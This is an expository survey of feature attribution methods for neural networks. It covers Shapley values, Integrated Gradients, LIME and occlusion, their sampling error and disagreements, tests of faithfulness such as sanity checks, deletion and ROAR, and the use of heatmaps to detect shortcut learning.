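All five rows correctly describe the same function at the same point, with a baseline of (0, 0) wherever the method needs one. A loan officer can see from the occlusion row that the applicant would keep the full score after losing all income. An officer who relied on the Shapley value of 0.5 instead could wrongly expect the score to fall. If the officer wants shares that add up to the score, occlusion doesn't provide them, but Shapley values and Integrated Gradients do. The choice between those two depends on whether the features should enter one at a time, as in Shapley values, or together, as in Integrated Gradients.

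Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can also agree. For the model that multiplies its inputs, Sarpong and Commey show that both methods give (0.5, 0.5) at (1, 1) with a zero baseline. This agreement depends on the function and the baseline, so it may not hold at other inputs.

### What it means to remove a feature

A network needs a number for every input, so removing a feature means replacing its value, and the replacement determines v. Three choices of replacement are common. Here x_S denotes the values of the features that are kept, and X denotes values that vary across the data.

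- **A fixed value:** v(S) = f(x_S, r), where r holds the baseline values of the other features.
- **Marginal draws:** v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)], the average output when the missing values come from randomly chosen people in the data.
- **Conditional draws:** v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], the average output over people who have the same values x_S.

Some replacements keep information about the feature they are meant to remove. Covert and colleagues note that blurring an image doesn't remove large objects such as mountains. For tabular data, LIME samples a replacement that differs from the original value, so the replacement still depends on that value.

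Marginal draws create people who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment. The network still produces an output for them, but its training did not determine what that output should be. Conditional draws avoid such cases but require estimating how the features vary together for every possible set S, which is hard with many features. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional draws. To make Kernel SHAP practical, they assumed that the features are independent, which makes conditional draws the same as marginal ones. The SHAP software uses marginal draws by default, so its default results differ from the original definition when features are correlated.

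### True to the model or true to the data

The choice between marginal and conditional draws can decide whether a feature that the model ignores gets credit. Suppose a bank records an applicant's income, x1, and savings, x2, but its model outputs only the income, f(x1, x2) = x1. Both features are measured in standard deviations from the average and follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.8, and the applicant is at (1, 1).

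With either kind of draw, v is 0 when neither feature is known and 1 when income is known. The difference arises when only savings are known. Marginal draws take income from everyone in the data, so its average is 0 and v(savings) = 0. Conditional draws take it from people whose savings are also 1, and their average income is 0.8, so v(savings) = 0.8. The Shapley value of savings is then

½ · (0.8 − 0) + ½ · (1 − 1) = 0.4.

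Marginal draws give (1, 0), and conditional draws give (0.6, 0.4). Savings receive 40% of the credit from a model that never reads them.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) produced the same effect with health data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input, but it received a nonzero conditional Shapley value because it is correlated with the inputs. Its marginal Shapley value was zero.

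Researchers had disagreed over whether conditional or marginal draws are right in general. Some objected that conditional draws can credit features the model doesn't use, and others that marginal draws can test the model on impossible inputs. Chen and colleagues argued that the choice depends on whether the user wants to learn about the model or about the world, and they offered an experiment for each case.

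Researchers trained a loan classifier on data from the lender LendingClub, then reset each applicant's highest-ranked features to their average values. The predicted risk of default fell much more when the features were ranked by marginal Shapley values than by conditional ones. This outcome was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model the marginal Shapley value of a feature is its weight times its distance from the average, w_i · (x_i − μ_i), which is exactly the change that resetting it produces. The experiment illustrates the argument for marginal values well but adds little evidence for it.

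To test how well attributions explain the world, Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a linear model with a penalty that favors using few genes. When several genes are correlated, such a model may use one and leave out the rest, including those that matter biologically. Conditional values spread the credit over the correlated genes, and ranking the genes by these values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal values. When the researchers used a different penalty that keeps correlated genes in the model, the model itself spread weight over those genes, so marginal values could also credit them.

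Covert and colleagues still defend conditional draws as the only kind consistent with the rules of probability. That is a good reason to use them to measure how much information a feature carries about the output, but it doesn't make them suitable for finding out whether a model uses the feature. With conditional draws, a feature that has no effect on the output can receive a nonzero attribution. With marginal draws or fixed values, a nonzero Shapley value, if computed exactly, shows that changing the feature changes the output for some combination of the other features.

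### Sampling error and how to measure it

Software usually approximates attribution values. LIME and most forms of SHAP rely on random samples, so a second run on the same model and input can give different numbers. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) gave an early warning of this problem in LIME.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, put intervals around the numbers. Their methods, BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, treat the linear fit as a statistical model in which each output is the linear prediction plus a random error:

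f(z) = Σ φ_i z_i + ε, with ε drawn from a normal distribution with variance σ²/π(z).

σ² is the overall size of the errors, which the method estimates, and the weight π(z) makes the errors smaller for copies close to the input. Bayes' rule then gives a probability distribution for each coefficient, centered on the value that ordinary LIME or Kernel SHAP would report. Slack and colleagues tested the resulting intervals by computing them from 100 altered copies and checking whether they contained the value computed from 10,000 copies. Intervals meant to contain that value 95% of the time did so in 91–97% of cases for BayesLIME and 88–98% for BayesSHAP, depending on the dataset.

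The same calculation predicts how many more copies an explanation needs. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many copies in total. For pictures of the digit 4, the number needed ranged from 200 to 5,000 at the loosest precision tested, and up to 20,000 at stricter ones. A fixed number of copies will therefore be more than some inputs need and far too few for others.

These intervals make one kind of claim strictly verifiable, since "the coefficient lies between 0.15 and 0.25" has a known chance of error. But the claim is about the coefficient LIME would reach with unlimited samples, which depends on the choice of weights. For the applicant at (3, 1), that coefficient is 0.2 with one set of weights and 0.5 with another. Slack and colleagues acknowledge that their methods, like LIME and SHAP, are weak where the model is highly nonlinear. Their error term ε does give users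 some warning, because it stays large when a linear model fits badly.

The intervals also leave out uncertainty in the input. If the bank knows an applicant's income only approximately, the attribution is uncertain too. Wang, Zhang and Lim (2021), in *Show or Suppress?*, measure this uncertainty by drawing many plausible versions of the input, computing attributions for each, and showing the spread of the results.

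Recent measurements suggest that sampling error is large enough to change the explanation a person receives. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran Kernel SHAP five times for each case, using a different sample of 100 people as the baseline each time, a sample size common in SHAP's tutorials. On a dataset of 45,000 borrowers with ten features each, two runs on the same network and the same borrower ranked different features first 42.9% of the time. On two much smaller datasets, the top feature stayed the same in about 96–97% of runs.

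The attribution values changed much less than the rankings. Hwang and colleagues measured the straight-line distance between the lists of attributions from two runs, and almost no pair of runs exceeded the level they had set as a reference for random variation. Their explanation is that several features had nearly equal attributions, so a small fluctuation was enough to reorder them. A user who sees the values with their intervals would recognize a near tie, but someone who receives only the top reason, as a rejected applicant might, would not.

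Instead of a random sample, the SHAP software can use a few representative averages, computed by clustering the data, as the baseline. Repeated runs then agree closely, but on the borrower data their results were about three to eight times further from the results with the full training set as the baseline than those from random samples were. Changing the baseline changes v, so the clustered version consistently computes attributions for a slightly different v. Explanations could also be unstable when the model was highly confident in its prediction. Hwang and colleagues recommend running SHAP several times and reporting the spread, although a single run over 9,000 borrowers took them about 24 hours on one graphics processor.

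### Disagreement between methods

Taking more samples can't remove differences between methods that compute different things. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named this problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 84% of the data scientists they interviewed had encountered it in their daily work. They also compared six methods on four tasks. According to Sarpong and Commey's summary, the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 means that both explanations rank the features in the same order, and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated.

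For a linear model with a baseline of zero, occlusion, Shapley values with fixed replacements and Integrated Gradients all give feature i the attribution w_i · x_i, its weight times its value. If the methods disagree despite a shared baseline, the model must be nonlinear in some feature or have interactions between features somewhere between the baseline and the input. *XALIGN* (2026), which compares SHAP and LIME on weather and credit data, found that their attributions sometimes differed in size or even in sign for the same range of a feature's values. It lists nonlinearity, interactions and sparse data among the possible reasons, and recommends examining the ranges where the methods disagree before acting on a prediction.

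*XALIGN* also treats agreement as a practical sign that an explanation is robust. This can fail, as it does for the applicant at (3, 1), where the gradient and occlusion both give attributions of (0, 0) even though income and savings together account for the entire score. Agreement is even weaker evidence when a network has been trained to produce it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that explanation methods agree more on them. The choice of method may matter less for the resulting network, but the explanations then describe that network, not the original.

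The format of a feature can also affect attributions. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) kept the prediction model fixed and replaced exact values of a feature with bins, such as "40–49" for an age of 43. At most 5.8% of predicted classes changed, but up to 94% of cases kept the same predicted class and had a large change in their SHAP values. These changes were mostly in the size of the attributions, not in which feature came first. With five or more bins, LIME's attributions changed no more than they did between two runs on identical inputs, but this noise was large enough to hide an effect of binning.

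### Retraining an equally accurate model

Developers usually replace a deployed model with a retrained one if accuracy doesn't drop. The attributions may still change, because training starts from random weights and uses the data in random order. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 networks that differed only in these random choices. Accuracy barely varied on images. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, it averaged 86.7% with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points.

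Apicella and colleagues compared pairs of networks that predicted the same class for the same input. They scored features using the gradient, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and layer-wise relevance propagation, then measured what fraction of the top 5–25% of features the two networks shared. The networks could reach the same prediction from different features. Varying the starting weights generally produced the least overlap in the three datasets without photographs or clothing images, while the source of randomness mattered less on photographs and clothing images. The number of networks with nearly equal accuracy didn't indicate how much their attributions would differ. Apicella and colleagues caution that low overlap doesn't prove that two networks work differently inside, since the attributions may describe both imperfectly.

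This can happen without any error in the attributions when features are correlated. Suppose income (x1) and savings (x2), measured in standard deviations, are always equal in the training data. One network may learn f = x1 and another f = x2, with identical accuracy on such data. At (1, 1), marginal Shapley values correctly give (1, 0) for the income model and (0, 1) for the savings model. Conditional values give (0.5, 0.5) for both. They stay the same after retraining, but only because they don't show which of the two features the model uses. If an applicant's income and savings later differ, the two models will give different outputs for that applicant.

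Attributions depend on the type of model as well as on random choices in training. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applied SHAP to models that agreed on their predictions, found that their attributions still disagreed, and traced the disagreement to the class of model. Hwang and colleagues compared the effect of retraining with SHAP's own sampling error. Retraining generally mattered more on their two small datasets, with 392 and 988 cases, and sampling error mattered more on the two with about 45,000. Drawing more samples for SHAP would therefore help most on the large datasets, while much of the variation on the small ones would remain even with exact Shapley values.

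In *How Much Can I Trust You?*, Bykov, Müller and colleagues (2020) estimated this variation without training a hundred networks. They used dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off units. Leaving it on after training turns one network into many slightly different ones, and they computed a relevance map for each. They then made a map of each pixel's 5th-percentile relevance, in which a positive pixel is one that is positive in 95% of the individual maps. In a photograph of a castle, the ordinary map highlighted both the castle and a lamppost, while the 5th-percentile map highlighted only the castle.

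The cautious map helps identify which evidence networks trained this way would consistently rely on. It is less suitable for auditing the network in use, which normally runs with dropout off and a single set of weights. If that network responds to the lamppost, the ordinary map correctly includes it, and removing it because other networks would ignore it hides a fault.

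## Testing whether an attribution reflects the model

An attribution is faithful to the degree that it matches how the model behaves, whether or not it convinces people. Researchers can't measure faithfulness by comparing an attribution with the correct one, because they don't know the correct attribution for a real network.

Researchers can know part of what a network uses if they build it for the purpose, like the one with disconnected rows that exposed a flaw in Grad-CAM, or plant a watermark in its training images. For a network already in use, they have to test what would follow if the attribution reflected the model. The attribution should change when the model changes, and removing the features it ranks highest should lower the output more than removing others. Randomizing a model's weights takes little compute, deleting features takes many runs of the model, and retraining can mean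 training hundreds of new networks, so it makes sense to run the tests in that order and drop any method that fails an early one.

### Randomizing the weights or the labels

An edge detector is a simple filter that traces the outlines in a picture. It involves no trained model, yet its output can look much like a saliency map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests that catch attribution methods with the same weakness. One of them randomizes the network's weights:

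1. Compute the map for an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers, and compute the map again.
3. Continue downwards until the whole network is random.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

In the other test, the tester shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it has memorized more than 95% of them. This network does no better than chance on new images. The tester compares its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of CT scans. If the map for a scan stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map explains nothing about the relationship between scans and diagnoses.

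Adebayo and colleagues ran the tests on a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labeled photographs, and on smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed, so both methods passed. Guided Backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed when the weights were randomized. This method computes a gradient but sets negative slopes to zero at every ReLU on the way back, which gives crisp, attractive maps. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies these maps by a Grad-CAM heatmap, also failed.

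Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. In their maps for a photograph of a bird, the bird's shape was still recognizable after several blocks of layers had become random. The ranking of pixels by absolute score also stayed similar. But the signs were scrambled, and the correlation between the signed rankings fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both methods multiply a slope by the pixel's value or its distance from the baseline, so the image remains visible in the map even when the slopes are meaningless. For a linear model with random weights, the gradient is white noise, while Integrated Gradients returns a noisy copy of the input. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate one when the network was trained on random labels.

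If an attribution map stays the same after the network's learned weights are randomized, it can't support the claim that the model used a feature. Passing this test doesn't establish that a map is accurate. Grad-CAM passed, although it can highlight parts of an image that have no connection to the output.

### When an unchanged map is the right one

An unchanged map counts against a method only if the correct map should have changed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that on standard datasets the correct map may stay much the same. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a good map for a trained network and a map for a random network might both highlight it. The similarity would then come from the task rather than the attribution method.

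They designed tasks in which the maps for a trained and a random network should differ. For one task, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognize which images were incomplete. For another, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each image, then trained one network to name the addition and another to name the digit. They also placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to label the pair by the espresso. In each case, Guided Backpropagation gave clearly different maps for the two networks. In the tasks with several objects, it highlighted the object that determined the label. The plain gradient did the same, so both methods passed.

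The evidence consists mainly of example maps, but it shows that Guided Backpropagation doesn't always ignore what a network has learned. It also makes the test less useful for choosing a method. Yona and Greenfeld agree that nobody should debug a model with maps that don't depend on the model, but they suspect that this requirement is too weak to distinguish between the many methods that meet it.

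The measure of similarity can distort the result too. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network*, examined the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch. For patches A and B, one of its factors is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a constant. If an attribution method returns fresh random noise each time, σ_AB is about zero and so is the similarity. In a test that rewards low similarity, pure noise therefore gets close to the best possible score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which may explain part of their success.

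Binder and colleagues also show that randomizing the top layers leaves much of the model as it was. If the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, no change higher up can make the output depend on it, so a correct attribution stays at zero. Strongly active units tend to dominate the output whatever random weights follow them. If two groups of units are the same size and one is ten times as active, their formula gives the weaker group only about a 3% chance of contributing more. Some networks have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer of such a network, its new raw scores were still clearly correlated with the old ones, so a faithful map should also stay similar.

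Their experiments on 1,000 ImageNet photographs support this. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did worse than gradient methods when the weights were randomized, but clearly better when the researchers replaced the highest-scored patches with blurred copies and measured the drop in output. Several of the researchers helped invent LRP, so they had an interest in this conclusion, but the argument about noise can be checked without trusting them. They recommend using randomization only to decide whether a method passes, not to rank those that do. Keeping the signs of the scores also matters, because Integrated Gradients can fail the randomization test on absolute values and pass it on signed ones.

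### Deleting and inserting features

Deletion tests leave the model alone and change the input. The usual procedure is:

1. Rank the features of an input by their attributions.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 5% with some neutral value, and record the model's output for the original class.
3. Repeat with the next 5% until nothing is left.
4. Average the recorded outputs, which gives the area under the deletion curve.

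A lower area is better because it means the output fell early. An insertion test instead starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the highest-ranked features first, so a higher area is better. Both tests need a random ranking for comparison, because removing any feature may lower the output.

Deletion tests use only the order in which an attribution ranks the features. For the credit applicant at (3, 1), the scores are 1, 1 and 0 whether we remove income or savings first, so the test gives the same result for attributions of (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75).

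The choice of replacement also has a large effect. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested seven saliency methods on a network that classifies breast MRI scans as having no lesion, a benign one or a malignant one. The network is a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and computes "attention" weights for how much each patch draws on the others. They replaced patches with black, white, or the darkest value in the scan. They also tried attention masking, which excludes a patch from the network's computations. The table gives the area under the deletion curve for three of the methods and a random order.

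| Order of removal | Black | Darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, every method scored about the same as a random order. The black value lay far outside the range of real scans, so it probably disrupted the network's output wherever it appeared. With attention masking, the methods' scores differed clearly from those of the random order. Gradient Attention Rollout, which combines attention weights with gradients, was slightly ahead of Grad-CAM with black patches and slightly behind with white ones. Poolpol and colleagues treat this as a change of ranking, but the confidence intervals overlap. The stronger finding is that the gap between good and random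 maps disappeared with black patches.

HiResCAM did worse than Grad-CAM with every replacement. It has been proven faithful only for certain convolutional networks, and this network is a transformer. The maps' appearance was also a poor guide to their faithfulness. In a malignant case, all the class-specific methods highlighted the lesion, but their deletion scores differed considerably. The network was right only 57% of the time, but a map can still accurately reflect how an inaccurate model makes its decisions.

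The choice of replacement can also change which method ranks as most faithful. In *AIM*, Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026) compared three kinds of replacement on images, sound recordings and brain-wave recordings: zeros, values interpolated from neighboring features, and values altered to mislead the network. For all six kinds of input features they tested, the top-ranked method was different with misleading values than with zeros. On images, for example, Grad-CAM ranked first with zeros and interpolation, but a smoothed variant of it ranked first with misleading values.

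Hsieh and colleagues ran a control in which they removed the top-ranked features of a random attribution, then the bottom-ranked ones, and compared the damage. Both sets are random samples of the features, so the gap in damage should average zero whatever replaces the removed features. Hsieh and colleagues nevertheless interpret a large gap as bias caused by the replacement. The control is still worth running because it indicates how large a gap can arise by chance or through a programming error.

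The main objection to deletion tests is that altered images are unlike anything the model was trained on. To measure how much this matters, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average color. A standard network, ResNet-50, identified 76.68% of the original photographs correctly and only 0.5% of the altered ones. But new networks trained on altered photographs reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still held most of the information, so the first network's drop in accuracy came mainly from unfamiliar input.

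### Removing features and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain", to separate lost information from unfamiliar input:

1. Compute an attribution for every image in the training and test sets.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked 10% of pixels with the average color.
3. Train a new network from random weights on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
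4. Repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels, training five networks each time.

If the removed pixels held the information needed for the task, the new network should do badly. A small experiment with 16 features, only four of them informative, shows the advantage over deletion. The researchers used the worst possible ranking, with the informative features last. Accuracy still fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it held steady until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones began to be removed.

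On ImageNet and on collections of food and bird photographs, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking at every level of removal. They did no better than an edge detector. SmoothGrad didn't help, and it made the gradient and Integrated Gradients do worse. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the scores from the noisy copies before averaging them, and VarGrad takes the variance of the scores.

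These results are worrying for anyone who relies on the popular methods, but ROAR tests how well a new network can learn from the remaining features, not the network that somebody wants to explain. In the earlier example, the model uses only income, although savings always equal income in its training data. If a tester removes income and retrains, the new model uses savings and loses no accuracy, so ROAR scores the correct attribution as worthless. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until all the redundant features are gone, and they recommend testing several levels of removal and looking for a sudden drop.

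Images contain a lot of redundancy. In experiments on small photographs, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels were removed when the ranking came from Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation or a version of SHAP. Accuracy fell earlier with Grad-CAM and the researchers' own method, so both had found important features. Grad-CAM scored slightly better than their method, which they suspected was due to its smooth maps. When they smoothed their own maps, the two methods scored about the same. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias in favor of blurry maps, both in ROAR and in a variant that fills the gaps with noisy interpolation. This is probably because a network can infer a missing pixel from its neighbors but not a whole missing region,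 so a method can score well by removing pixels in clumps.

Cai and colleagues identify another leak in ROAR, which removes the features with the highest scores first and so leaves those with large negative scores in the image until the end. A negative score often means that a feature is stronger evidence for another class, as with the part of a 7 that looks like a 1, but the feature can still be very informative about the right answer. Once the positive features are gone, the retrained network learns to rely on the negative ones, and its accuracy stays high even if the attribution was correct. They prove that, under their definitions, the negative features become more informative after the positive ones are removed.

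They illustrate the effect with Integrated Gradients and a photograph of a kite. After they removed 90% of the pixels, negatively scored pixels still covered the object. Networks retrained on the 10% of pixels with the highest scores were over 20% more accurate than those retrained on the pixels ROAR left, so the method had found useful features. When the researchers removed pixels by the size of their scores, ignoring the signs, accuracy fell to 6% below that for random removal. Hooker and colleagues' results hint at the same problem, because squaring the scores, which also discards the signs, lifted all three basic methods slightly above random.

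Cai and colleagues propose keeping the highest-ranked features instead of removing them. To save time, they don't retrain the whole network but adjust only its last layer, using a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds. This is about 100 times faster. They run the test twice, once keeping the top features and once removing the features with the largest scores of either sign, and measure the area between the two accuracy curves. A larger area is better:

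| Network and data | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, handwritten digits | 26.01 | 39.48 | 72.48 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | −1.44 | 5.24 | 20.03 |
| EfficientNet, STL-10 photographs | −0.41 | 0.92 | 21.67 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 2.84 | 9.58 | 21.50 |
| Swin transformer, ImageNet | −5.02 | 14.43 | 3.31 |

Integrated Gradients ranks first on four of the five networks, whereas under ROAR its rank varied from best to worst. Cai and colleagues count this as a success for their test because theory led them to expect Integrated Gradients to rank first. That reasoning is partly circular, since the test was meant for checking whether the theory holds in practice. The test also replaces features with the same baseline that Integrated Gradients uses, which may favor that method. Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping the top features, and found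 that all methods then scored about the same.

The result for the Swin transformer is more persuasive because it went against expectations. Integrated Gradients did hardly better than a random ranking. The path from the baseline to the image may have a long flat stretch, where the slopes carry little information about the features. The effects of different features could also cancel out. For example, if f = (x1 − x2)², the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 1), the output is zero along the entire path and both attributions are zero, although changing either feature alone would change the output. A version of Integrated Gradients that adds noise to the points on the path scored 30.05 on the same network.

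### Criteria that contradict each other

Even well-defined criteria for faithfulness can disagree because they require different things. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares three common ones. Let s(x) be the model's score for the predicted class, φ the list of attributions, and R a set of features that an explanation singles out, such as the two with the highest attributions.

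- **Infidelity** measures how well the attributions predict changes in the score. For a random change I that is subtracted from the input, it is the average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])². Lower is better.
- **Sufficiency** is s(x) minus the score when only the features in R remain. Lower is better, because it means that those features nearly reproduce the score by themselves.
- **Comprehensiveness** is s(x) minus the score when the features in R are gone. Higher is better, because it means that the score depended on them.

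Sufficiency and comprehensiveness come from work on text models, where testers keep or delete words. An explanation can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For the credit applicant at (3, 1), an explanation that names only income has a sufficiency of 1 − 1 = 0, the best possible value, because income alone gives the full score. Its comprehensiveness is also 1 − 1 = 0, but for this measure 0 is the worst possible value. Removing income doesn't lower the score, because savings alone give the full score too.

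Shanklin and colleagues prove that for any two of the three criteria, there are explanations that the two rank in opposite orders. Their example is a model with four features, each of which is either present or absent. The score with all four present is 20. Removing one feature at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three attributions and take R to be the two highest-ranked features:

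| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution does better on one criterion. The first matches the effect of removing single features exactly, so its infidelity is zero. But its two highest-ranked features alone score only 1 point out of 20, which gives it the worst sufficiency. The conflict doesn't come from measurement error or unfamiliar inputs. It doesn't depend on strange model behavior either, because adding a feature never makes the model less confident. The proof shows that careful measurement can't rule out such conflicts, but it doesn't establish how often they occur in trained networks.

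Even a single criterion can rank two attribution methods differently depending on which features the tester removes. For a credit applicant at (1, 1), occlusion gives (0, 0) and Shapley values give (0.5, 0.5). If the tester removes one feature at a time, the score never falls, so occlusion has an infidelity of 0 and Shapley values have an infidelity of 0.25. If the tester removes both features together, the score falls by 1. The Shapley values add up to exactly this drop, so their infidelity is 0, while occlusion's is 1.

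Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement, and that anyone choosing a criterion needs to justify it by the setting in which people will use the explanation. Someone who tells a user that a decision depended on certain features should test comprehensiveness, while someone who claims that those features were enough should test sufficiency. Specific claims are also easier to verify. One extra run of the model can confirm or refute "setting these two features to zero lowers the score by 14", but nobody can check "this map is faithful" until somebody specifies which changes to make, what response to expect, and how to combine the results.

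### Rankings that change with the model

*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, by Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, gives developers reasons not to skip this work by using whichever method won a published comparison. The researchers tested 11 methods on three networks, using ImageNet and ten collections of medical images, and ranked the methods by six measures. These included deletion, insertion, infidelity and sensitivity, which is how much a map changes when the image changes slightly.

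A different method ranked first on each network. SmoothGrad had the best overall rank on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, but was near the bottom on ViT-Base, a vision transformer, where Grad-CAM ranked first. Simple occlusion ranked first on CLIP, which learned to match images with captions. CLIP's image network has the same architecture as ViT-Base, so the difference probably comes from how they were trained. Rankings also varied with the type of image. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had the best average rank for ImageNet and the worst for CT scans.

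The measures also ranked methods differently within a single network. On ViT-Base, Grad-CAM had a high insertion score of 0.525, but its deletion score of 0.138, where lower is better, was about twice that of Guided Integrated Gradients, a variant that adapts the path to the slopes. Infidelity differed little between methods, while sensitivity varied by nearly a factor of ten. A stable map isn't necessarily faithful, since a method that returned the same map for every image would be perfectly stable.

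An average over six measures can hide such trade-offs, so which methods ranked highest overall matters less than the fact that the top methods changed. Kowsar and colleagues also included only images that the network had classified correctly, so their rankings may not hold for errors, which are often what a developer most wants to explain. Anyone who plans to use an attribution method therefore has to test it on their own model and kind of data. Even then, good average results over thousands of images don't guarantee that the map for one patient reflects the model.

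### What practitioners do

*Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods in a recent project. About 71% had used feature attribution, and they named 16 techniques. Respondents most often chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented (52.9%) or because it was popular (47.1%). Only 29.4% mentioned rigorous research behind the method.

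Of the 34 respondents, 23.5% either hadn't evaluated whether explanations were faithful or had assumed they were, and 44.1% said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality. More respondents compared explanations with expert knowledge (44.1%) than used sanity checks (38.2%) or quantitative measures (35.3%). An expert can judge whether a highlighted region makes medical sense, but not whether the network used it. If the network relies on something irrelevant, a faithful map will look wrong to the expert and an unfaithful one may look right.

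The sample is small, so these percentages are rough, and people who answer a survey about explanation methods may be more careful than most. Published research puts more emphasis on testing. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness, but only 11% formally defined what their explanations were meant to achieve. Without such a definition, it is hard to choose between conflicting criteria.

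Despite these gaps, most people in the survey were satisfied, with 44.1% saying the methods had helped significantly and another 32.4% saying they had helped moderately.

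## Using attributions to find shortcuts a model has learned

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data for reasons that will not hold elsewhere. A model that relies on one can do very well in testing, because developers usually take the test data from the same collection as the training data, so the shortcut works there too. Researchers also call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

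Nobody can test a model for a shortcut they haven't thought of. Heatmaps might help people notice such shortcuts, because they can draw attention to a part of the image that has nothing to do with the task.

### The horse and the source tag

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that computes statistics of small image patches and feeds them to a linear classifier. They recognized horses about equally well, with average precision of 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier.

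The researchers then computed heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider. For some pictures, the Fisher vector classifier's heatmap mainly highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a small copyright tag. The researchers looked through the collection and found similar tags on about 20% of the horse pictures. Other researchers had been using these photographs for almost a decade without noticing the tags.

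Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the pictures to confirm that the classifier relied on the tag. When they cut the tag out of a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognized the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labeled it a horse. The heatmap showed the researchers what to edit, but the edits would be good evidence even if the heatmap had been wrong.

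### Clustering the heatmaps

Many pictures don't contain the shortcut, so a person who looks at a few heatmaps can easily miss it. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which sorts large numbers of heatmaps into groups:

1. Compute a heatmap for every picture of a class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Calculate how similar they are to each other, for example with s_ij = exp(−‖h_i − h_j‖² / 2σ²) for heatmaps h_i and h_j, where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance.
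4. Apply spectral clustering, which uses the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of a matrix built from these similarities. A large gap between successive eigenvalues indicates well-separated groups.
5. Look at the pictures in each group and work out what the model is responding to.

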